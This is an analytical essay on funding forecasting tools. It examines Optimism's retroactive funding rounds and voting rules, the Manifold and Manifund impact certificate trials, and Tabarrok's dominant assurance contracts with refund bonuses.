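In round 2, a badgeholder, as Optimism calls its voters, had to nominate each project, and voters found this slow and awkward. Rewards depended on the mean of the votes, so one extreme vote could change a project's reward. For round 3, Optimism let anyone apply and replaced the mean with the median, the middle vote. It also let badgeholders publish lists of recommended rewards, so that others could rely on someone who knew a subject better.

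The round received nearly 1,600 applications, many of them spam. Reviewers excluded most of the applications, leaving 643 projects for 145 voters. The median voter spent 16 hours on the round, or about 90 seconds per project if divided equally.

The lists didn't solve this. Anyone with a badge could make one, most of the 20 most-used lists gave no clear reasons for their amounts, and a few voters used theirs to promote their own projects.

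A project needed votes from at least 17 badgeholders to receive anything, so applicants campaigned. In a small, unrepresentative poll, badgeholders had each received more than 15 direct messages from applicants. Voters also chose which projects to review, and some reviewed mainly those they already knew and liked. Several called the round a popularity contest. Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* reports that voters struggled to tell weak projects from good ones with little reputation. (Open Source Observer measures the use of open-source software and supplied data for the rounds.)

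The median created a different incentive for projects that were sure of reaching 17 votes. If 17 fans each give a project 50,000 OP, its median is 50,000. If 18 lukewarm voters then give it 5,000 each, the median drops to 5,000, although more people now support it. A well-known project therefore did better by writing only to its fans, while a little-known one gained by writing to every badgeholder because it still needed to reach 17 votes.

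Fame seems to have had more effect on whether a project was funded than on how much it received. A recipient in the top 1% received about 300,000 OP, less than seven times the median. Small applicants did especially well for their size. Protocol Guild, which supports more than 100 full-time Ethereum contributors, received the largest reward, but this came to only about 6,000 OP per contributor, while 112 people who applied as individuals received an average of about 15,000 OP.

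The 20% of apps on Optimism's main network that brought in the most fees received only 5% of the rewards. Nearly all of the top 30 recipients were general Ethereum projects. Optimism saw this as a failure to reward the work that drove its growth. But the voters may have valued Ethereum's shared infrastructure more, which the rules did not forbid.

Filecoin, a data-storage network that copied the mechanism, also provides evidence of favouritism towards established projects. In its second round, 92% of the money went to returning applicants. Owocki attributes this to a structural tendency for "what was useful?" to become "what do I already know about?" That is plausible, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of applicants were returning. Returning projects may also have received more because they continued to do good work.

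### Round 4: voting on metrics

Optimism designed Round 4 to reduce overload and guesswork for badgeholders. It limited the round to apps running on the Superchain and asked badgeholders to vote on metrics of success, such as transaction fees or number of users. Each badgeholder chose some of the 16 metrics and assigned them weights. Software then calculated what every project would receive under those weights, and Optimism combined the ballots.

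Voting time fell from 16 hours to an average of two. In a survey reported in Optimism's *Retro Funding 4*, 71% of the badgeholders who responded thought metrics were more accurate than reviewing projects one by one. They rated their satisfaction with the results at 4.8 out of 7.

The rewards were far more concentrated than before, with the top 20% of applicants receiving about 70% of the money. The measures themselves probably contributed more to this than fame did, because the busiest apps often had many times more activity than the typical one. About three-quarters of the projects were also new to the programme.

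The metrics introduced new problems. An app can inflate its transaction count by paying people to use it or by running bots, so ten of the 16 metrics counted only "trusted users", whose accounts looked as if they belonged to real people. Some voters thought this test excluded too many real users, and others thought it let in bots. The test also worked badly for apps that create a new account for each customer, because an account with no history looks like a bot.

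Some voters also misunderstood what they were choosing. Four of the metrics were on logarithmic scales, which shrink large differences. On a base-10 scale, for example, an app with 1,000 transactions scores 3 and one with 10,000 scores 4, so ten times the activity raises the score by only a third. Badgeholders were still discussing what this meant near the end of voting.

Voters could add a bonus for open-source projects, and 80% of ballots did. But auditors found problems with 20 of the 94 projects that qualified, mostly files whose licences conflicted with the project's open-source licence. Voters could also see how each project performed on each metric, so they could decide whom to reward and then choose weights to match. Some favouritism was therefore still possible, though voters now had to find a metric that suited their favourite.

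### Round 5: experts and smaller ballots

Round 5 covered work that transaction counts don't measure, such as research and the software underlying Ethereum and the OP Stack. Badgeholders went back to judging projects, but Optimism randomly assigned each voter one category of 20 to 30 projects. It also invited 27 outside experts to vote alongside 84 badgeholders, and classified 29 of those badgeholders as experts based on their records on the code-sharing site GitHub.

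Despite the smaller ballots, Cervone found in *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)* that round 5 had the flattest distribution of funding of the first five rounds. Cervone, a co-founder of Open Source Observer, calls it a "peanut butter spread". Four-fifths of voters gave something to every project in their category. The lowest-ranked recipient got 37,000 OP, a larger grant than 70% of projects received in round 4.

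The pool shrank from 30 million OP in round 3 to 8 million in round 5, so Cervone's observation that several large projects received less is misleading by itself. Protocol Guild's reward fell from 663,000 OP to 223,000, but its share of the pool rose from 2.2% to 2.8%. Comparing two projects within each round is more informative. The Ethereum program go-ethereum received eight times as much as a smaller project, Hildr, in round 3, but only two and a half times as much in round 5.

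A flat distribution of funding rewards projects for splitting their work into several applications. In the discussion of *Lessons learned*, Cervone estimated that a small project typically got 1–2% of a category's money and a large one perhaps 3–5%. A large project that entered as five small ones could therefore expect 5–10%. Upnode received 62,000 OP in round 3 and 285,000 OP for three applications in round 5, though it may have done more work in the meantime, and separate applications can honestly describe separate work.

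Experts distinguished more sharply between projects than other voters did, casting 17 of the 22 ballots that varied most. If only experts had voted, go-ethereum would have received 146,000 more OP. Experts agreed more than other voters about which projects were best, though not about how much each deserved. In a survey after the round, about 80% of respondents preferred the experts' allocations to the non-experts'.

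That preference is weaker evidence than it seems, because respondents may have deferred to the "expert" label and no independent measure showed which allocation was right. One badgeholder objected that Optimism had discouraged citizens and guests from discussing the projects, so the experiment compared experts with people who had no chance to learn from them. Even experts seem to have struggled with research. In the category for developing the OP Stack, their votes differed least from everyone else's, and the rewards were the most even.

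### Would a better voting rule have helped?

*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules Optimism used to combine votes in its first four rounds. Round 1 added up the square roots of voters' allocations, round 2 used the mean, and rounds 3 and 4 used versions of the median. None of these rules was strategyproof, meaning that voters could sometimes get a result they preferred by misreporting their views.

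If the mean of the votes sets each project's share, a voter can gain by exaggerating. Suppose one voter thinks project A should get 75% of the money and project B 25%, while a second voter wants everything to go to B. The mean gives A 37.5%. If the first voter claims to want 100% for A, the mean rises to 50%, which is closer to the 75% that voter wanted.

A median resists such exaggeration, since raising a vote from 75% to 100% usually leaves the middle vote unchanged. But the projects' medians rarely add up to the pool, and scaling them to fit gives voters a reason to exaggerate again.

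Briman and colleagues recommend a rule called moving phantoms. It adds artificial votes (one more than the number of voters) to the real ones, then gradually raises the artificial votes from zero until the medians add up to the pool. Under this rule, voters never gain by lying, provided they want the final division to be as close as possible to the one they favour.

In simulations based on round 4 data, the moving phantoms rule made it harder to bribe voters and reduced the influence of any single voter. On other measures, its improvement over Optimism's median rules was often small. It also came third, behind the quadratic and mean rules, at recovering the simulation's "ground truth", which was the preferences the artificial voters shared before the researchers added individual differences. This ground truth did not measure what any project had achieved. If all the voters overrate the same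 famous project, every one of these rules will overpay it.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) recommend quadratic voting in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, a study partly funded by the Optimism Foundation. They simulated 133 voters and 374 projects and found quadratic voting much more resistant to manipulation than the mean or the median. However, they tested different attacks on different rules, so part of the difference may come from the attacks.

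Quadratic voting also rewards people who trade votes. Suppose two voters have 100 tokens each and favour different projects. If each spends all their tokens on their own favourite, each project gets √100, or 10, votes. If each splits their tokens equally between the two projects, each project gets 2√50, or about 14.1, votes, which is 41% more. Yu and colleagues suggest changing the voters often so that they have less reason to return favours, but that would be difficult in a field with few qualified judges.

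### Season 7: choosing an algorithm

By the end of 2024, Open Source Observer had concluded that people are good at judging which of two projects is more valuable but bad at judging by how much. It also thought one round a year per subject was too slow for anyone to learn from the results. It proposed using a data-based formula to suggest rewards and having people correct the formula.

Optimism put much of this into practice in Season 7, in 2025. Badgeholders chose among three algorithms for apps and three for programming tools, and Optimism paid rewards for each month from February to July. In *Unpacking the evaluation algorithms behind Optimism's latest funding round*, Cervone explains how the algorithms worked.

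The algorithms for apps scored each measure, such as transactions, fees or money held in the app, on adoption, growth and retention. If an app had 1,000 transactions in January and 5,000 in February, its adoption score would use February's 5,000, its growth score the increase of 4,000, and its retention score the lower of the two months, 1,000. Badgeholders chose the Goldilocks algorithm, which emphasises retention. A single month of artificial activity adds little to a retention score, though a developer could keep it up for longer.

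Programming tools have few transactions of their own, so the algorithms scored them through their links to apps. They first scored apps by economic activity, then passed credit from each app to the software packages it depended on and to tools connected with it through developers' work on GitHub. A library that many busy apps needed could score highly even if no ordinary user had heard of it. The winning algorithm, Arcturus, favoured tools with many such dependents. This directly addressed the weakness of Gitcoin's GG24 round, where tools that programmers use every day had lost out to more visible projects.

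Letting voters choose a formula saved them a lot of work, but it did not move money away from established projects. Of 325 applicants for the app rewards, 200 had received something by July, and about two-thirds of the money had gone to projects more than a year old. Still, only about a third of the recipients had also received money in round 4, and the top five were all new to the list. The public formula probably encouraged teams that expected to score well to apply, and made clear to all of them what to maximise.

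### Did the rewards change what builders did?

Open Source Observer wrote in its review of rounds 2 to 5 that it did not yet have data showing that retroactive funding produced better outcomes. The question was easier to study in Season 7, because Optimism had monthly data on every applicant.

Between January and June 2025, transactions at the apps that applied rose by 29%, and the value of customers' assets held in them rose by 21%, from about $3.8 billion to $4.6 billion. But two apps, Uniswap and Morpho, attracted more than $1 billion between them. Without them, the total fell by $235 million. Some of the growth probably also came from assets moving out of unfunded apps on the same networks, which would not have benefited Optimism.

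Comparisons with other networks are also inconclusive. The value of assets on the Superchain rose by $417 million while a rival network, Arbitrum, lost $580 million, but the two began to diverge only in April, and other incentive schemes were running at the same time. Optimism earned fees worth 3,177 ETH (Ethereum's currency) in the first half of the year and paid app builders OP worth about 2,713 ETH. The programme therefore looks affordable, but most of those fees might have come in without it, so the figures don't show that the spending produced a return.

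In interviews with dozens of builders, young teams that had found some users often called the rewards decisive in hiring people, paying for servers or concentrating on their best idea, and some planned their work around the metrics. Mature projects said the money didn't change their plans, and they mostly saved it or passed it on as incentives for their own customers. The mature projects' answers are more convincing because recipients have a reason to describe rewards as useful. If they are right, much of the money went to teams whose behaviour it could not affect.

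A fairer test would be to pay a random half of the projects that barely qualify and later compare them with the other half. Optimism's analysts suggested this after Season 7, but the programme then shrank and nobody appears to have tried it. Most of the figures above come from the group that built the reward algorithms, although its data and code are public.

### The programme stops

In July 2025, Optimism's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8* suggested a maximum of 20 million OP, including 8 million for apps. The apps version that passed at the end of the month allowed at most 1.35 million OP. It is unclear how much of this Optimism paid. In January 2026, a forum user wrote that retroactive funding had been closed for about six months.

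On 8 January 2026, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that the programme would pause for at least 12 months. Optimism wanted to concentrate on business customers and its own software, and had found that coordinating many separate teams was inefficient. The *Guide to Season 9* (2026) added that letting the community allocate money no longer fitted Optimism's business strategy. Neither announcement claimed that the rewards had failed to produce useful work.

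The pause has since become harder to reverse. In June 2026 Optimism indefinitely suspended the Citizens' House, whose members had voted on the rewards, citing low and falling participation. In August, Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) still listed 859 million OP for retroactive funding, of which only 81.4 million had been committed. Optimism had said in January that it might use the rest for something else. Such reservations can change, since Optimism's voters have already approved moving tokens reserved for users into a fund for business partnerships.

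This is strong evidence against relying on the second premise. Optimism had set aside more money than any comparable programme, published its intentions and paid out for several years. But a team that began work in late 2025 hoping for a reward in 2026 found no round to enter. Builders who remember this will want a larger reward or a firmer commitment before they trust the next funder.

### What carries over to forecasting tools

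A retroactive round for forecasting tools could easily avoid overloading voters. Only six forecasting projects received matching money in Manifund's EA Community Choice round, and even a much broader round might attract no more than the 20 to 30 entries on a round 5 ballot, so judges could try every tool. A funder wouldn't need to build a voting system, since Celo, another cryptocurrency network, used free software that grew out of round 3 to reward 89 projects.

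The flat votes in round 5 point to a more serious problem. Keeping Guesstimate online costs far less than running Metaculus, so judges who want to give everyone something could overpay Guesstimate and barely help Metaculus. Judges could instead compare tools in pairs, which people seem to do better, and the funder could decide in advance how steeply rewards should rise with rank. The rules would also have to define what counts as one tool, since QURI could reasonably enter Guesstimate, Squiggle and Squiggle Hub separately.

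Expert judges would be valuable but hard to keep independent. In round 5, voters cast 2,926 votes on projects and declared 19 conflicts of interest. In forecasting, many of the people who understand a tool best have built a rival, worked with its developers or depended on the same funder. A panel of users, such as analysts at government agencies, would have fewer of these ties but might know less about the underlying software.

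Round 4's metrics transfer poorly to forecasting tools. Optimism wanted users to pay more in transaction fees, so measuring those fees came close to measuring its goal. Forecasting tools have no equivalent measure, and counts of users or citations can miss the most important decisions the tools inform.

The algorithm for programming tools is a closer match, because it gives credit to software that helps other work. A funder could trace which AI-risk reports use Metaculus forecasts and which published models run on Squiggle. But Optimism's calculation started from the economic activity of apps. A forecasting version would need people to decide how much each report or model was worth before it could credit the tools.

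Season 7's emphasis on retention would suit tools that mainly need maintenance. A calculator that the same analysts use every year would keep earning rewards without adding features, whereas an ordinary project grant usually requires something new. The rewards would still arrive after the costs, so a new tool would need savings, a grant or an investor. An established tool could pay this year's costs from last year's reward as long as the rounds continued.

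## Impact certificates and a trial on forecasting projects

Retroactive rewards arrive after the rent is due. Impact certificates bring in investors to cover the gap.

An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a project and any later reward. The project's founder sells some or all of the certificate to fund the work. If the project goes well, a foundation may buy the certificate from whoever owns it by then. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Buterin both proposed versions of this idea. Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets* (2022), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to venture capital for charity.

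Investors, rather than the foundation, predict which projects will succeed, and they lose their own money when they are wrong. They can also back a plan that grantmakers think is impossible, and profit if it works.

### A founder, an investor and a buyer

The forecasting calculator described earlier costs $60,000 to build and has a 50% chance of proving useful and earning $150,000 from a foundation. Its certificate is worth $75,000 on average. The developer keeps 20% and sells the other 80% to an investor for $60,000. If the calculator proves useful, the investor receives $120,000 and the developer $30,000. If it doesn't, the investor loses $60,000 and the developer owes nothing.

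At that price the investor only breaks even on average. An investor who wants a 20% return for the risk and the wait would value the whole certificate at $62,500, and the developer would have to sell 96% of it to raise the money.

Doubt about whether the final buyer will pay also lowers the certificate's price. If a break-even investor sees a 90% chance that the foundation will pay as promised, the certificate is worth $67,500 and the developer must sell 89% of it to cover the cost. At 70%, selling the whole certificate would not cover the cost, so the calculator goes unbuilt, although the foundation would have valued it at more than it cost.

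### The 2023 trial

Alexander and the prediction market Manifold tested impact certificates in March 2023, only on forecasting projects. They promised to spend between $20,000 and $40,000 on finished work. For legal reasons, only accredited investors could buy the certificates, which roughly meant people with more than $1 million or an income above $200,000. Each founder set the lowest valuation they would accept, and an auction determined the price.

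Investors funded 18 projects. About six months later, five judges valued each one, and Alexander offered to buy the certificates at the median valuation. The judges included Alexander, Manifold co-founder Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, who later argued that donors should stop funding forecasting.

Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* (2023) reports that investors had spent $33,220. The medians added up to $21,125, and only one project had made its investors money. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three. Investors as a group did worse than these totals suggest, because some of the $31,125 went to founders who had kept a share.

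The table shows four of the five projects the judges rated most highly. Some valuations are calculated from the size and price of investors' shares.

| Project | Valuation when investors bought | Final valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Classes on rationality and effective altruism | $300 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament | about $5,000 | $9,200 |
| Manifolio, a betting calculator | about $5,300 | $9,200 |
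| Research on forecasting long-term effects | about $3,000 | about $2,000 |

The classes brought the highest return. Max Morawski planned to teach about 10 students at the University of Maryland, and 60 came. Benjamin Cosman had bought the whole certificate for $300, so he received the $7,500 and Morawski got none of it. Alexander regretted this and invited Morawski to ask for help with other expenses.

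Alexander acknowledged that the classes had little to do with forecasting. The one dissenting judge suspected that the others had paid what they thought Open Philanthropy would pay. A reader found it close to parody that a panel of rationalists had judged teaching rationalism the most successful project. Alexander replied that keeping 60 students for a year was far more than anyone had expected.

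Manifolio was closer to the tools that forecasters use. A user enters a Manifold question and a probability, and the site uses the Kelly formula to calculate how much play money to bet. The formula balances potential gains against the risk of going broke. The judges thought Manifolio was well made and met a real need, but marked it down because few people used it.

Chen invested in Manifolio, helped judge it and helped pay for it, and Manifold stood to benefit from the tool. Alexander decided not to worry about this, partly because the round was a test but mostly because Chen was giving away more than he stood to gain. That is reasonable for a small experiment. But Manifolio and OPTIC became profitable only when the two organisers raised their offers, so just one of the three successes came from the agreed rule.

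### Where investors and judges disagreed

The best-funded project received $8,000 to subsidise real-money markets on Polymarket. It did what it had promised, but the judges couldn't see what it added to the many markets already there, and Alexander counted it as a failure by the investors. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Chen pointed out that a member of the founder's family had put in $7,400 of the $8,000. Outside investors had therefore risked only about $600.

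Excluding the family's stake, investors spent about $26,000 on work that the judges valued at $21,125–$31,125. This comparison is a better guide to how well outsiders chose, but it understates what the round cost because it omits the family's money.

The Base Rate Times, a website that presents prediction-market forecasts like a newspaper, had the opposite problem. Its founder, Marcel, valued it at $20,000, and nobody invested. Marcel built it anyway, and the judges valued it at $6,000, but it received nothing because it had not raised money in the market. Alexander thought an ordinary grant would have worked better because it would have paid what the site cost to make. One investor blamed the $20,000 valuation and argued that people who cover their own costs should still be able to sell their certificates at the end. Chen agreed to allow this in future rounds.

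Both the Base Rate Times and Morawski's classes suffered because their founders had to price their own work. A reader suggested that every founder keep 25% and have the rest priced at auction. That would have given Morawski $1,875 of the final payment. Manifund, the charity that grew out of Manifold and ran the market, liked the idea of a default split.

The judges disagreed most about Devansh Mehta's attempt to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. Abramovitch valued it at $50,000, more than the other judges assigned to all 18 projects combined, while the median valuation was $1,000. Abramovitch saw a 5–10% chance that it would be worth more than $1 million. Chen found that reasoning fairly sensible, but thought $50,000 was far too much for design mock-ups and some supporting code.

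Abramovitch's $50,000 valuation alone would have brought the mean of the five valuations to at least $10,000. The median does not reflect how strongly one judge believes in a project. An investor objected that in a real market, the person who values a company most buys it. But that buyer would be spending their own money, while a judge could name $50,000 without spending any.

Alexander felt that the trial had failed Mehta. Certificates were supposed to free funders from making predictions, but Mehta's project was unfinished, so the judges had to predict its future. Alexander offered Mehta and the main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and a later valuation of anywhere from $0 to $10,000.

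Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, and Chen gave it 6. An investor whose $2,000 had fallen to $1,489 gave it 9, because the organisers had got $31,000 of useful work without risking money on projects that failed. One founder admitted that none of the code, data or writing promised in return for $540 had appeared, a loss the funder would have borne under an ordinary grant.

Alexander's low score reflected the gap between what investors chose and what the organisers wanted, which he called "pretty damning". Investors had tried to match the organisers' preferences. Domenic Denicola, who owned most of OPTIC, listed "Would Scott like this?" among the main criteria for choosing projects. This was sensible with essentially one buyer, but it means the trial mostly tested how well investors could guess a few people's tastes.

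Another reader suggested that the judges publish their first impressions before anyone invested. Alexander replied that doing this for hundreds of applications would take longer than choosing grants in the usual way. He hoped that future markets would have many buyers.

### The 2024 market and its missing payout

Manifold ran a second market for its own community from November 2023 to February 2024 and paid $16,000 to 12 projects. It made monthly offers so that founders would not have to wait until the end. Nobody accepted the early offers, because they covered only the work done so far and founders expected more later. Manifold's staff also grew tired of evaluating projects. Successful projects included Sandberg's work on Manifold's code and wasabipesto's updates to Calibration City. But the best projects had raised nothing from investors, so Manifund concluded in its 2024 retrospective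 that a simple prize would have worked as well.

A larger market followed as part of ACX Grants, Alexander's programme for charitable and scientific projects. Alexander gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, and projects that didn't receive a grant could sell certificates. The five prospective buyers were the next round of ACX Grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and three funds run by EA Funds, which support work on the long-term future, animal welfare and the effective altruism movement. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* lists forecasting among the interests of two of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

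This time anyone could invest, but any payout would be in credits that investors could only give to charity. About 50 projects joined. Investors put a total of about $50,000 into 12 of them, at a combined valuation of about $200,000, so founders kept roughly three-quarters of the certificates. One of the 12 was a proposal for news based on prediction markets.

Fewer people invested than Manifund had hoped. One reason is that the market contained only projects Alexander had already declined to fund, so most of the obviously good ones were missing. The auction also confused people. To attract more interest, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. The money came from the donor Anton Makiievskyi, who later gave one of them another $5,000. The volunteers helped allocate about $17,000 in total, so roughly a third of the investment was charitable money from the start. Some of the volunteers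 strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit.

The buyers had agreed on a rule for setting prices. Manifund gave the example of a conference that a fund would have given $20,000 in advance, believing it had a 50% chance of going well. If an investor paid for the conference instead and it went well, the fund would buy the certificate for $40,000. Over many such projects, the fund would spend the same as if it had made the grants itself.

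The rule addressed a real problem. In an example from a commenter on Manifund's announcement, Alice needs $1 for a project that a funder values at $10. An ordinary $1 grant leaves the funder $9 better off. If the funder instead pays the full $10 for the certificate, Alice and her investor take the entire gain and the funder is no better off.

But the rule doesn't cover projects that the fund would have rejected. In the commenter's second example, a project costs $10 and the funder sees only a 1% chance that it will produce $100 of value, so the funder would never have made a grant. An investor sees a much better chance, pays for the project and turns out to be right. With no grant to divide by the probability of success, the rule doesn't give a price. Certificates were supposed to help with this kind of disagreement. Manifund replied that each buyer would decide for itself.

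By mid-2025, when the certificates were coming due, Alexander had also found it hard to apply the promise to judge finished projects by the same standards as new proposals, because finished projects have a track record. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* calls the promise "meaningless/underspecified". Alexander considered asking experts what each result was worth, or somehow hiding from them that the work was already done.

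Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), published in October, announced 42 new grants and said that Alexander had not got to the certificates yet. None of the five buyers appears to have announced a payout since, though some may have paid privately, and the Long-Term Future Fund is closing. Investors were expecting prizes in 2025, so anyone who has watched this delay would have good reason to pay less for the next certificate.

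Meanwhile, the 2025 round of ordinary grants gave $80,000 to three forecasting projects, more than investors had put into all 12 certificates. One of them, Molthrop's, received $5,000 for simpler ways to view prediction markets, a year after Molthrop had raised nothing in Manifund's quadratic round.

### Why Chen still wants a bigger market

In 2026 Chen proposed a session on impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, but nobody signed up. *What happened to impact markets?* (Chen, 2026) recounts this and explains that Manifund had hoped to prove the idea through small demonstrations, but that this "didn't pan out". Small markets were not worth the complication. The 2023 trial had required an auction, legal checks on investors and five judges to distribute $31,000. Small markets also needed people who could assess projects as skilfully as early start-up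 investors do, and such people are scarce.

Manifund also had little to do during the six months it waited for the first projects to finish. In that time, a donor offered to fund regranting, in which selected experts each give away a budget. Regranting and ordinary fundraising became most of Manifund's work.

Chen nevertheless thinks impact markets are the best known way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. Markets already coordinate trillions of dollars in the technology industry, new AI fortunes are about to enter philanthropy, and language models could make it cheaper to value unusual projects. The argument about overhead is good, because designing and explaining a market takes about as much work for $50,000 as for $50 million.

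The comparison with the technology industry is weaker. A company's shares are valuable because customers pay the company, which doesn't depend on any one shareholder's goodwill. The last buyer of an impact certificate gets only the credit, so the price depends on a philanthropist continuing to want that credit. A larger budget doesn't remove the risk that the funder will stop paying. Optimism had set aside 859 million OP for retroactive rewards and still stopped paying them.

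As a simpler alternative, Chen also suggests that charitable founders set up ordinary companies. Small funders could buy shares early on. If the work proved valuable, a large funder could pay the company a prize or buy shares at a higher price, and the early funders would make a profit. Established law covers all of this. Metaculus could try it because it is a public benefit corporation, but QURI is a nonprofit and has no shares to sell.

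In the comments on *What happened to impact markets*, Chen said that Manifund was not going "full steam ahead" with the idea. It will start with pretend-money demonstrations, publishing estimates of how much good different projects and funds have done.

### Objections to certificates

Depending on a few buyers is expensive as well as risky. A commenter on the 2023 results argued that investors who don't know a buyer's tastes will demand a higher return, which the buyer has to pay. With many buyers, an investor could back good work and expect somebody to want it. Manifold sought more buyers through *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders*, which invited donors interested in forecasting, biology and social science, but all five funders that signed up were either Alexander's own programme or established funders close to effective altruism.

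Valuing projects early brings back the guesswork that certificates were meant to remove. If the final buyer pays for expected growth, investors will look for projects that seem promising to judges, which one commenter called "optimizing for hype over substance". Alexander compared the trial to selling shares in a young company before it goes public. The judges had to consider both results and potential, because waiting for the students to finish their careers would have taken decades. A short deadline also steers investors towards quick results, since six months is long enough to show that a betting calculator works but too short to show the same for a platform that forecasts AI's effects in 2035.

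Some of the money will go to work that would have happened anyway. Alexander thought this was true of most of the 2023 projects, in the sense that an ordinary grant would have paid for them at cost. But he argued that a young market has to start by slightly overpaying for existing work, and that new projects will follow once founders trust it. The Base Rate Times doesn't fit either point well, because it went ahead without a grant or an investor.

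A commenter raised the same objection in 2026. Chen agreed that limiting a market to a narrow group, such as the graduates of one fellowship, would help, but said such a market would eventually turn into a prize. Chen also liked the commenter's suggestion of giving the best grantees extra money to spend as they wish. Coefficient Giving already does more of this, though it doesn't repay the people who funded those grantees first.

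The most serious objection is that investors may profit from funding projects that do more harm than good on average, as *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) argues. Suppose a website ranks power companies by how easily hackers could break into them. It has a 50% chance of doing $1 million of good, because the companies improve their defences, and a 50% chance of doing $3 million of harm, because attackers use the list. On average, it does $1 million of harm. But if a foundation would pay $200,000 for the certificate after a good outcome, an investor could pay up to $100,000 for it without expecting a loss, because investors share in the reward but don't pay for the damage.

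Alexander's answer, in *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, was to screen out dangerous projects before they reached the market and to ask buyers not to reward any project that could have caused harm, however well it turned out. This reduces the problem, but buyers must then judge how risky a project looked at the start, much as a grantmaker would. It also conflicts with recruiting more buyers when there are too few, since a single careless buyer can make a dangerous gamble profitable. Alexander considered AI safety projects especially risky in this respect, but a probability calculator or a site for tracking one's own predictions could do much less damage.

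## Assurance contracts and refund bonuses

Impact certificates depend on finding a buyer after the work is done. In an assurance contract, a tool's users pledge money in advance and pay only if total pledges reach a stated threshold. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way.

In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed adding a refund bonus to assurance contracts, an extra payment to everyone who pledged if the campaign misses its threshold. He called the result a dominant assurance contract. Bonuses have usually raised success rates in the laboratory, but people have rarely tried them elsewhere, and then mostly to raise small sums.

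### Why a plain assurance contract can fail

Suppose ten organisations each value a new forecasting tool at $15,000. The tool costs $90,000 to build, so together they would gain a net $60,000. The developer asks each for $9,000 and promises to build it only if all ten pledge.

Nobody can free-ride here, because a single refusal stops the project. But an organisation that expects someone else to refuse has no reason to pledge, since it gets nothing either way. Pledging also takes some effort, such as getting a manager's approval. If that effort costs $500, an organisation that expects failure does better by staying out. If all ten expect failure, none pledges and the project fails.

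*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) distinguishes this problem from free-riding with the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to stop a flood. Even people who would never knowingly free-ride will stay home if they expect too few others to help, because a lower dike is useless. An assurance contract protects them from wasting their effort but doesn't give them a reason to expect success.

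### How the bonus changes the game

The developer now promises $2,000 to each organisation that pledges if the total falls short of ten. The table shows what one organisation gains.

| | All nine others pledge | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| It pledges | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| It refuses | $0 | $0 |

Pledging is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the others do, even after subtracting $500 for the effort. An organisation that expects the project to fail will pledge to get the bonus, and if all ten reason this way, the project succeeds and the developer pays no bonuses. Tabarrok compares this to a bank's promise to repay every depositor in full, which can prevent the panic that would make the promise expensive.

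The argument works only if the project needs all ten pledges. Suppose the developer allows for one refusal by asking each organisation for $10,000 and going ahead with nine pledges. If the other nine pledge, the tenth organisation gains $15,000 by refusing and only $5,000 by pledging, so it has a reason to free-ride.

The project can still succeed. If exactly nine of the ten organisations pledge, none of the nine wants to withdraw, because withdrawing would stop the project. But the ten have to agree on which one doesn't pledge, and if they can't, each may in effect pledge at random. If they all use the same probability, in equilibrium each pledges about 86% of the time and the project succeeds about 59% of the time. Without the bonus, those figures fall to 82% and 43%, and there is also an equilibrium in which nobody pledges.

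Requiring all ten pledges is risky too. If one organisation values the tool at only $8,000, it will refuse to pay $9,000. The contract then fails, even though the group values the tool at $143,000, far more than it costs, and the developer owes the other nine a total of $18,000 in refund bonuses. Even if all ten want to pledge, the contract fails about 40% of the time if each has an independent 5% chance of missing the deadline.

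### Who pays when a campaign fails

In Tabarrok's design, the organiser pays the bonuses, so a developer who charges exactly what the work costs has no surplus to cover that risk. Charging each organisation $10,000 and still requiring all ten would leave a $10,000 surplus if the campaign succeeded. The developer would then break even on average if the chance of owing $18,000 were about 36%. The price could rise to almost $15,000, though Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to lower it.

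Developers rarely know what each user would pay. Tabarrok considers a case where users' values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The most profitable contract then requires pledges from about half the users and succeeds only about half the time. With many users, the bonus also has to be about as large as the pledge.

Tabarrok writes that the organiser's expected profit in this case grows in proportion to the number of users, but under the paper's formula it grows with the square root of that number. If 100 users each value a tool at between $0 and $1,000, its total value averages $50,000, but the organiser can expect only about $2,000 after paying bonuses and before paying for the work. With 10,000 users, the total value is about $5 million and the organiser can expect about $20,000.

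A dominant assurance contract works much better when users value the tool about equally, because the organiser can set a price that almost everyone will accept. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that these contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum. A forecasting tool with ten known institutional users is therefore a better candidate than one with thousands of anonymous visitors.

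A sponsor could take on the risk instead. Gitcoin's *dominant assurance contracts* lists sponsors and treasuries as possible sources of the bonus money. A foundation that doubts whether users want a $90,000 tool could set aside $18,000 for bonuses, and would keep all of it if users pledged the full $90,000.

### Laboratory experiments

Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas ran the first experiment on refund bonuses in 2017. They studied the effects of bonus size, group size and information. Participants could not see pledges build up. Tabarrok wrote that bonuses increased the supply of public goods in the experiment (*Making Markets Work Better*, Cato Unbound, 2017), but Liu, Li and Swallow read the same results as showing no significant improvement except in some settings and periods (*Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*,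 2020).

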